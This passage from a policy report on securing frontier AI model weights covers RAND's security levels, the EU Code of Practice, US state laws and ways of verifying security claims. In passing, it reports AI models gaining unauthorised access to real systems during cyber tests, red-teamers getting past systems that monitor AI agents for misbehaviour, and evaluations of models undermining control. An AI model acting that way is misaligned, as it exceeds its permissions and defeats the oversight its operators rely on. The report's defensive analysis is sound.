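Better security at one company may not much reduce the chance that someone steals a powerful model. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, that chance falls only to about 60 per cent. The benefit to the public could be even smaller, because thieves who gave up on that developer might try the others. If all five cut their risk to 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

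This calculation depends on the models being equally capable. If one company is far ahead, a thief cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere, so protecting that company's weights does much more good. Unlike a pause in development, security also protects the company's own investment. A developer that reached SL4 alone would lose some speed, but its competitors could no longer catch up by stealing its work.

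Anthropic partly accepts this. It has made three commitments for situations in which it can be confident about its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
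| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises will rarely apply unless companies can learn a lot about each other. Developers have good reasons to keep their security details secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in. The table also omits the likely case where several companies are close together and only some are careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to.

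The main objection to conditional commitments is that each company can wait for the others. If two developers have similar models at level 2, and both have a clause like Google's that accepts security matching other companies' practice, each can cite the other's security as a reason to stay at level 2. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. They found such clauses in OpenAI's framework and in Anthropic's earlier policy. Anthropic's earlier commitment was therefore also partly conditional, since the policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones.

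Waiting is especially risky for security because the higher levels take a long time to reach. If developers start work on SL4 only after they all agree to it, they could have dangerous models for years before they can protect them properly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also argues for going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its competitors feel pressure to adopt them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is only his account, but it gives a plausible reason a company might gain from better security before anyone else has it.

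*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a model's release and limited its use by staff while it improved its safeguards. This shows that a leading developer can accept such a delay without waiting for its competitors. However, the safeguards were against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, not theft of the weights, and six weeks is short compared with the years that SL4 might take.

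Anthropic has made it harder to justify its decisions by pointing to competitors. If a comparison with them plays a major part in a decision to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, the company must explain the comparison in its risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report, but neither has to require SL4. Anthropic believes outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough.

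## How laws, codes and policy proposals use the levels

Governments have mostly left developers to decide how well to protect their model weights. The European Union came closest to adopting one of RAND's levels. Two drafts of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI told developers to meet SL3, but the final version mentions RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance.

The Code of Practice supports the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks, and the Code describes one way to meet this and other duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 13 independent experts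 wrote the Code with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

The safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

### How SL3 entered the Code and left it

| Version | Operative words | Who sets the goal |
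|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | The Code |
| Third draft, March 2025 | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | The Code |
| Final text, July 2025 | "a goal that specifies the threat actors" | Each company |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) introduces SL3 because people who commented on the first draft wanted more concrete requirements. It invites comments on the choice of level and encourages companies to aim for SL4 or above if they expect states to try to steal their models.

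The change from "benchmark" to "security goal" could have significantly changed what companies were asked to do. RAND uses "benchmark" for a level's list of measures, so the second draft, read literally, meant that companies should follow the SL3 list. The drafters may have used the word more loosely, since they also wrote their own list. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets an outcome to achieve instead, and its phrase "or equivalent" would have let companies argue that another goal was just as good.

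Both drafts also applied SL3 to unreleased research insights as well as weights, and the third draft counted AI systems among the possible insiders. RAND had not designed SL3 to cover research insights or AI insiders.

METR's reference to "at least RAND SL3 security goals" comes from this third draft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the third draft, so it does not summarize the final Code. The imaginary developer promises "SL4+" before it develops models that could substantially automate AI research, although METR notes that security measures at that level "have not yet been developed". METR published a new template after the Code was final. In its August version, METR (2025) no longer mentions SL3 in the summary of security measures and refers only to protection against "threat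 actors".

### What the final Code requires

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each company to write its own "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The company also has to consider what its models can do now and what they will probably be able to do later.

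These are roughly the attackers that SL3 covers, but the Code does not specify how capable they are. A company that follows the Code could plan for a weaker criminal gang than the one RAND describes. It might also exclude its most capable employees from the attackers it plans for, as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard. The Code does not make clear whether this would be acceptable. The list does not name states, but a leading AI developer could not plausibly claim that it doesn't expect attacks from them.

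Dropping SL3 made a practical difference to at least one company, Google, which committed to sign the Code. Google recommends only its own level "2+" for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The third draft would have required it to meet SL3 or an equivalent for every model with systemic risk, but the final text lets it set 2+ as its goal if it can justify the remaining risk.

An appendix lists 25 security measures and the purpose of each. For example, companies keep a secure register of every device that stores weights so that they can account for all copies. A company may replace a measure if the alternative achieves the same purpose, but it must explain the replacement to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. Stating the purposes is an improvement on RAND's lists, which do not label measures by purpose.

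The measures do not correspond to any single RAND level:

| Protection | Final Code | Closest match in RAND's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | At least 256-bit, "as appropriate" | SL2 |
| Background checks | Staff and contractors who might get access to the weights or the systems that control it | SL3, which covers all employees |
| Number of people with direct access | Limited, but no figure | SL3, which suggests that no more than 20 people may copy the weights |
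| Outgoing data | Methods such as output limits, but no figure | SL3 and SL4, which give example limits |
| Confidential computing | "As appropriate" | SL4 |
| Independent layers of defence | Not listed | Two at SL3, four at SL4 |

A company could carry out all 25 measures and still fall short of SL3, for instance if it had only one layer of defence. It would also have some protections that RAND first requires at SL4.

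The final Code has weaker requirements for outside checks than the second draft. That draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final text asks for independent reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company makes the initial judgement about whether it is. The second draft also proposed numerical indicators, such as the share of copies of unreleased weights that had the required protections, with a target of 100 per cent. The drafters removed all of these indicators from the third draft.

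The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This follows RAND's reasoning that guarding weights achieves little once the public has them. The Code does not specify how to compare two models when one is better at writing software and the other at biology.

The only reference to RAND is in the rules on reporting. Before putting a model on the market, a company has to describe to the AI Office how its defences meet its goal. The description should cover how closely they follow outside standards and guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". A company that had aimed for SL2 could say so and still satisfy the reporting rule.

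*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to sign by 30 July 2025, and that Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to find its own way to show that its security is adequate. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, and could request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

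### Why the drafters may have dropped SL3

The chairs who led the drafting did not explain this change in their public statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect either to security levels.

The drafters seem to have dropped SL3 because they were moving away from outside documents in general, rather than because they thought it was too strict or badly designed. The best evidence is that the final list of measures also omits nearly all of the second draft's references to documents such as ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and to individual controls in the NIST catalogue.

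RAND's warning that the levels were not meant to be used as a standard may also have influenced the drafters. They could easily have heard it from RAND directly, since *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists RAND among the groups that took part in the process.

Industry pressure is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The IAPP reports that industry groups found the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a set of comments in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks for fewer detailed requirements on outside testing, staff qualifications and incident reports. It does not object to SL3, and its only request about the security commitment is to merge it with overlapping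 ones.

The final wording may have influence outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might indicate which norms will shape global expectations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) already compares five companies' safety frameworks, including Meta's, with the Code's security commitment. If other governments copy the Code, they will also let each company choose its own security goal.

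### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from being changed or taken by insiders or outsiders, and how it uses national standards, international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. The law does not name a RAND level or a minimum class of attacker, so a developer can cite SL3, use its own scale or list its practices.

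SB 53 holds a developer to what it has published. A company that promises SL3 and does not deliver it may have broken the law, so companies have a reason to make vaguer promises, such as "appropriate" security, that are much easier to keep.

New York's RAISE Act also lets developers choose their security level. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Planning only for amateurs would not have been enough, but "sophisticated" could describe anyone from a criminal gang to a major intelligence agency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

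Developers can try to satisfy both the EU Code and California's SB 53 with one document. METR (2025) marked which passages in a November 2025 version of its template for such a document came from each. Neither the law nor the code would require a company using the template to choose a RAND level.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety. It has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*; see also Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to companies as "police yourselves". The agreement is "morally binding"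 rather than legally binding, although it leaves room for later legislation.

The four layers set out who should check a company's controls but not which attackers those controls should stop, so a board could oversee a programme designed for SL2 as easily as one designed for SL4.

Any later legislation could cover weight security, and RAND's levels would be an obvious source. But the Accord is about safety in general, so a law based on it could instead focus on other matters, such as how companies test their models.

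The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill introduced in June 2025, would direct the National Security Agency to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft and to identify any "levels of security" that needed substantial government involvement. The phrase resembles RAND's, but the bill does not adopt RAND's scale, so the agency could use that scale or devise another.

### Proposals that avoid the levels

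Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry in its safety policy, but it did not ask governments to require that level. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposes that developers maintain a security programme that is "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and can withstand both outsiders and insiders (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

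Scaling security to the consequences of theft is sensible, but it does not give a regulator a way to calculate which level a developer needs. Two people could agree that the theft of a model would be catastrophic and still disagree about whether its developer needed SL3 or SL4. Anthropic's proposal relies more on disclosure. Developers would describe their security programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would also hire or assign people to try to break in, then tell the agency what kinds of weakness the testers found and whether the developers had fixed them.

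The proposed penalties are weaker for security than for transparency. The agency could seek fines if a company failed to test its models, publish a framework or report an incident, but poor security is not listed as grounds for a fine. A company with weak defences could still face penalties for lying about them. It could also face fines or a ban on new releases if an evaluator found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Otherwise, the agency might know that the weights were badly protected but have no clear power to act.

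Anthropic's proposal is stricter on reporting thefts than California's law, SB 53. The proposal would require developers to report any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights within 15 days. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. That condition could exclude the most important cases, because a state that steals a model to catch up in AI may not hurt anyone for years.

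Think tanks have been more willing than legislators to name a level. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, for example, makes SL5 its goal. A think tank can set a goal without deciding who would judge whether a company had reached it, but legislators have to decide that before they can fine a company for falling short.

### Naming a document or describing the attacker

A law that requires SL3 can be short because RAND's report already describes the attackers, the security measures and the reasons for them. Companies and regulators also work from the same text, and a company would find it harder to choose a convenient goal and declare that it had met it.

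Nobody has the job of keeping the 2024 report up to date, which is a problem for laws that cite it. If a law cites that edition, the list of measures stays the same while attackers improve. If the law cites whichever edition is current, RAND could change companies' legal duties by publishing a new one. RAND is a private organisation, did not ask for that power, and has no procedure for hearing objections from the companies affected. Its report also contains slips that would matter much more in a law, such as the SL5 casing requirement that no device could meet.

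The third draft of the EU Code avoided part of this problem by citing the SL3 goal instead of the list. If a rule requires a company to withstand ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months, the company has to improve its defences as AI makes those ten people more capable, even if nobody amends the rule. A rule that requires two layers of defence does not become more demanding as attackers improve.

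A legislator could write such a description into the law and leave RAND out. The law would then not depend on a document that nobody maintains, but somebody would still have to decide what ten professionals can do and whether a particular company would stop them. The experts who advised RAND agreed fairly well about criminal gangs and much less about states. A legal description would therefore work better at SL3 than at SL4 or SL5, where a company and a regulator could each find respected experts to support them.

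A standards body could also take over RAND's levels, which would let it revise them and settle what their terms mean. The UK government took this approach with its voluntary code on AI cybersecurity. Sotiropoulos explains in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the code will be the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The code sets baseline protections for many kinds of AI system, so it is no substitute for SL3 or SL4.

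The EU may eventually do something similar through a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that companies can use to show that they comply with EU law. The third draft of the Code described the Code as a possible bridge to one. Such a standard could specify the attackers and tests that the final Code leaves open. Until then, the AI Office has to judge each company's security goal itself. The chairs urged the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases.

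They also wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and set up a separate team to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They wrote that the office had excellent staff, but so few people and so many urgent deadlines that nobody had this job. Without such a team, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a goal a company set last year still fits the attackers it faces now.

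## How a claim to meet a level could be verified

Other industries have procedures for checking security claims. Three are similar enough to RAND's levels to be useful comparisons: FIPS 140-3 for encryption modules, the US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for its suppliers, and ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems.

### Three schemes that already do this

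The US and Canadian governments jointly run the programme that validates cryptographic modules against FIPS 140-3. A vendor has an independent, accredited laboratory test its module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's submission before adding the module to a public list. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* counts more than 1,000 active modules. US agencies must treat data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

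A module normally stays on the active list for five years, after which agencies should not put it in new systems. If someone reports a fault, the laboratory that tested the module examines the report first. If the fault is real, the programme can withdraw the certificate before the five years are up, and NIST says it will also investigate the laboratory's testing methods.

The certificates cover very little beyond the module itself. NIST's *Validated Modules* warns that the standard has no requirements about a module's supply chain, so nobody assesses the vendor's reliability or ownership during validation. A scheme for model weights would have to assess suppliers, because RAND lists attacks through them as a separate category.

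CMMC examines organisations, so it is closer to what an AI developer would need. At Level 1, a supplier assesses itself against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, which RAND also told companies at SL3 to match. Some contracts allow self-assessment at Level 2, while others require an accredited outside firm. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and the Defense Department does the assessment.

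ISA/IEC 62443 has four levels, which, like RAND's, are based on types of attacker. The lowest covers people who cause harm casually or by accident, and the highest covers determined attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. The standard also distinguishes the level a site needs, the level its equipment could support and the level the site has achieved. A factory can install equipment capable of level 3 but configure it so badly that the factory achieves only level 1.

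| | FIPS 140-3 | CMMC | ISA/IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Accredited laboratory, then government reviewers | The supplier, an accredited firm or the government, depending on level and contract | Often an accredited certifier, for products |
| Against what | Requirements for one module | 15, 110 or 134 requirements | Requirements listed for each level |
| What the public sees | Certificate, tested version and security policy | Very little; results go into government databases | Lists of certified products, but usually not the state of a site |
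| How a pass is lost | Expiry or withdrawal | Expiry, a missed deadline for fixes, or a later government assessment | Expiry or withdrawal, depending on the certifier |

ISA/IEC 62443 defines its levels by the type of attacker they are meant to stop, but certifiers check products against written requirements. They do not establish that a determined attacker with extensive resources would fail. The standard's choice of requirements for each level already reflects a judgement about what would stop that attacker. RAND's lists of security measures could be used in the same way, although its experts disagreed about whether the lists for the higher levels would be enough.

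### What a claim of SL3 covers

To verify a developer's claim to meet SL3, an assessor would first have to establish which models, sites and organisations the claim covers. Because a level applies wherever the weights are, the assessor would need a register of every copy and would have to check that the register was complete. The assessment would also have to include cloud providers and contractors who can access the weights.

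An assessment limited to a developer's own systems can miss a serious weakness at a partner, as three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 show. Its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside organisation's test environment had an internet connection that should not have been there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's internal security did not contribute, but acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. The incidents did not involve stolen weights.

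The scope also changes quickly. In April, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. By October it had added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own. An assessment from March would have described a very different set of systems. A FIPS 140-3 validation normally lasts five years, which would be much too long for a frontier developer, and even an annual certificate would need a rule about which changes void it.

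### Testing the list or the goal

The assessor next has to know whether the developer means RAND's measures for SL3 or its goal.

The list is easier to test. CMMC assessors divide the 110 requirements of Level 2 into 320 smaller points, which they check by examining documents, interviewing staff and running tests. They could check much of RAND's SL3 list the same way. For its limit of 20 people who may copy the weights, for example, an assessor could read the access list, ask an administrator how new names get onto it, and then try to copy a file from an account that isn't on it.

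Someone would first have to write these tests and decide when a different defence is an acceptable substitute. CMMC partly addresses the problem of missing measures. A supplier that scores at least 88 out of 110 can conditionally pass Level 2 if it fixes the remaining gaps within 180 days, but it can't postpone certain critical requirements. RAND's list does not identify which measures are too critical to postpone.

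A sensible assessment of SL3 would first check a developer against the list and, if it passed, have skilled people try to steal its weights.

### What an assessor can check

| Question | Best available evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is a control in place? | Settings, access lists, interviews and direct trials | An attacker may know a way around it |
| Has it kept working? | Logs and samples from several months | Staff may have bypassed it without leaving a record |
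| Can skilled people reach the weights? | Results of a well-funded attempt to break in | Real attackers may have better methods |
| Do the weights unlock only on approved machines? | Hardware attestation | An attacker may have extracted a key, or found another copy |
| Would a state's top-priority operation fail? | Expert judgement | The experts may not know what the state can do |

Red-teaming, in which testers try to break in, is the closest thing to a direct test of the goal. If the testers get the weights, the developer did not meet the level, at least on that day, but a failed attempt is much less informative.

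Suppose an assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that an SL3 attacker would succeed less than 20 per cent of the time, the range RAND treated as infeasible. If the true chance were 20 per cent, 14 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.8^14, or about 4 per cent. Thirteen attempts would not quite be enough. At RAND's budget ceilings, 14 full-scale attempts would cost:

| Attackers to imitate | Budget per attempt | Cost of 14 attempts |
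|---|---|---|
| OC3, for SL3 | $1 million | $14 million |
| OC4, for SL4 | $10 million | $140 million |
| OC5, for SL5 | $1 billion | $14 billion |

A large AI company could afford the testing in the first row and perhaps the second, but nobody will pay for the third. Even the figures in the first two rows are optimistic, because the attempts would not be independent and the developer's systems would change before the testers finished. Testers also can't blackmail employees or threaten their families, so some attacks that work through employees would go largely untested.

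Assessors can make a small test more informative by giving the testers a head start, such as an employee's login, which is on RAND's SL3 list. If the testers still fail, that is better evidence of security than a failure from outside, although it does not give a probability.

Hardware attestation can answer a narrower question more firmly. A processor signs a report about its own identity and the software it is running, and another computer checks the report before it releases a secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a version for model weights from OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of technology:

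1. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine that wants to run them asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
2. The machine's processors bind that challenge to a measurement of the software and to a key for the transfer.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches the conditions that the model's developer approved, the broker sends the decryption key, sealed so that only that software can use it.

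Attestation could give an assessor good evidence about copies at cloud providers and customers, where a developer otherwise has to rely on contracts. However, an assessor cannot tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. OPAQUE's public demonstration also uses synthetic evidence, so passing all 91 of its tests confirms the program's logic but not the security of any real machine. Attestation for one copy also provides no assurance about a second copy on a researcher's server.

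Anthropic has a prototype of a related check, which runs on its live service and verifies that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. The technique could help expose a tampered model or data hidden in the model's answers, but not theft by other routes.

### What nobody can observe directly

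RAND's goals use the word "likely" without specifying a probability or a time period. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for at least 66 per cent. The table applies some possible meanings of "likely" to the chance that a developer keeps its weights from being stolen for a year, assuming that each year is independent.

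| Chance of keeping the weights for one year | For three years | For five years |
|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 17 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 66 per cent | 29 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 51 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 86 per cent | 77 per cent |

A developer could describe any of these as "likely" to stop its attackers. With an 80 per cent chance of stopping them each year, it would still probably lose the weights within five years. If "likely" refers to a single operation instead, the annual figure also depends on how often attackers try. An assessor can't meaningfully judge whether the goal is met until somebody chooses a probability and a period. Even then, the estimate for SL4 and SL5 would rest on disputed opinions about states.

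Developers are understandably reluctant to promise a result. Anthropic commits to maintaining the rigour of its ASL-3 protections, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Anyone who certified that the company had met the goal would therefore be promising more than the company itself does.

The absence of any known theft of a developer's weights is weak evidence that none has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has already copied a model, and that the developer would notice 30 per cent of such thefts. If the developer has noticed nothing, the outsider should lower the estimate only to 0.14/0.94, or about 15 per cent. If the developer would notice 90 per cent of thefts, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent.

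How much a clean record shows therefore depends on how well the developer can detect theft. Assessors could test detection by having a red team try to remove a dummy file the same size as the weights and recording whether anyone responds. Reports of particular incidents don't provide the same information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an incident in which, according to Anthropic's own report, nobody took model weights. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is fast, but that figure excludes any time the intruders had before then.

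A short record without thefts would not be persuasive evidence that a developer meets a level, even if every theft were detected. A developer with a 63 per cent chance of having its weights stolen each year would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going three years without a theft.

### Certificates, penetration tests and indexes

Many technology companies already have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines whether the controls that a company describes meet a set of general criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For ISO 27001, an accredited certifier checks that the company runs a proper system for identifying and managing security risks. The certificate normally lasts three years, with checks in between.

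Neither specifies a class of attacker to defend against, and neither has rules for model weights. The company also largely decides which of its systems are assessed, so a certificate might cover the service it sells but not the cluster where it trains models. A developer at SL2 and another at SL4 could therefore hold identical certificates. An SL3 assessor could still save time by using a Type 2 report as evidence that routine controls, such as removing former employees' accounts, had worked for months.

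Outside penetration tests come closer to measuring resistance to attack, which is what the levels describe, but the company usually chooses the target and keeps the report. METR has shown that outsiders can publish useful accounts of such tests. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise in March 2026 in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, with one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. In both exercises, the testers found ways past systems that watch AI agents for misbehaviour, but they did not test whether a thief could take the weights. Their effort was nearer to RAND's OC2 than to OC3, although they had help from the companies.

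Public indexes mostly grade what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers. No indicator specifically covers weight security, although those on safety frameworks touch on it. In their review of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored seven companies zero on involving internal auditors, so an outside assessor at those companies might find few earlier checks to build on.

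### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, calls for outsiders with deep and secure access to assess developers against relevant standards and verify their claims about safety and security. Such an audit would suit a claim to meet SL3. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but these arrangements are narrower than the audits the paper proposes.

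Anthropic gave a METR team company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessors have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developer intends. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

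| Evaluator | Company | Published task | Does it include weight security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Not named, but the access is broad |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and safeguards; assess alignment | Not named |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Investigate whether models undermine attempts to align or control them | No |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment evaluations | No |
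| METR and Goodfire | OpenAI | Part of the programme on alignment, safeguards and monitoring | Not named |

None of these evaluators' published tasks includes judging whether a thief could steal the weights. "Red-teaming" in the Accenture agreement means trying to make a model misbehave, not trying to break into the company that owns it. METR at Anthropic is the most likely exception, since its team could presumably ask about security as part of a wider risk assessment. But METR's published reviews up to early November cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, and none has a title about weight security.

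Some of the evaluators may not have enough access even for their current tasks. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that restrictions on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the scheme falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the group secured the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work publicly. An SL3 assessor would need the same right, because failing to find a way in is weak evidence of security if the company kept the testers away from half its servers.

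Expanding these evaluators' remit would not be enough, because their expertise is in how models behave, and an SL3 assessment needs people who have carried out or investigated serious break-ins. Assessors for SL4 and SL5 would also need to know what state attackers can do, much of which is classified. The government-run assessments at CMMC's top level are a plausible model to follow for SL4 and SL5.

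Somebody would also have to decide what assessors may see and who pays them. Anthropic noted when it announced the Accenture partnership that there were no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled system for funding them. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. That money could pay for a lot of expertise, but an evaluator whose income depends on a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer.

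### Publishing a verdict without helping a thief

The main objection to publishing security assessments is that attackers will read them. A report that names the alarms a company uses, or a data centre that lacks a guard at night, could save criminals months of work. Anthropic removes material from the public version of its safety roadmap partly for this reason. But it gives the full version to all of its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The redactions therefore hide those details from outside criminals but not from a dishonest employee, whom SL3 is also supposed to stop.

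An assessor with access to the details can publish a conclusion without disclosing them. METR has already worked this way on other risks. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and commented publicly on the redactions. In its November review of the section on automated research, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from the review and whether the findings depended heavily on the removed material. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to take the company's word that it withheld only what it needed to.

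The terms have become better for the evaluator. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not, and it required no redactions. The review also relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Under the newer agreement, Anthropic cannot block METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

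A similar verdict on SL3 could state who did the assessment, when, which models and sites it covered, whether it tested the list of measures or the level's goal, and when the verdict expires. It could also give the red team's size, the access it started with, and whether it reached the weights. None of this requires disclosing a network diagram, and most of it would be of little use to a capable attacker, who will investigate the company anyway.

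Unfavorable verdicts are harder to publish because they can show thieves which developer to target first, as when one developer falls short of SL3 and its competitors don't. The assessor could give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators also provide for disclosure periods. But some weaknesses take years to fix, and publishing only favorable verdicts would not keep unfavorable ones secret for long, because people would draw conclusions when a verdict was missing.

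A confidential report to a regulator would avoid this, and CMMC works similarly. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but US bank regulators keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. Confidential ratings work there because the regulator can order a bank to change. No AI regulator in the United States has comparable power over weight security. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues noted that the law was unclear about what would count as a violation. For now, most of the pressure on developers would have to come from customers, investors and the public, who can't apply it if the verdict is secret.

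The assessors would also have to protect what they learned. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A firm that kept red-team reports on several AI developers would be a much more valuable target. It could reduce the risk by leaving the detailed findings on each developer's premises and taking away only the verdict.

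## Disputed claims about the level developers have reached

Outsiders have to judge which level a developer has reached from the developer's own statements, inference and leaks to the press. Much of the public argument has been about Anthropic, partly because it has published enough about its security for critics to dispute its claims.

### Anthropic's claim of May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the standard and described the step as a precaution.

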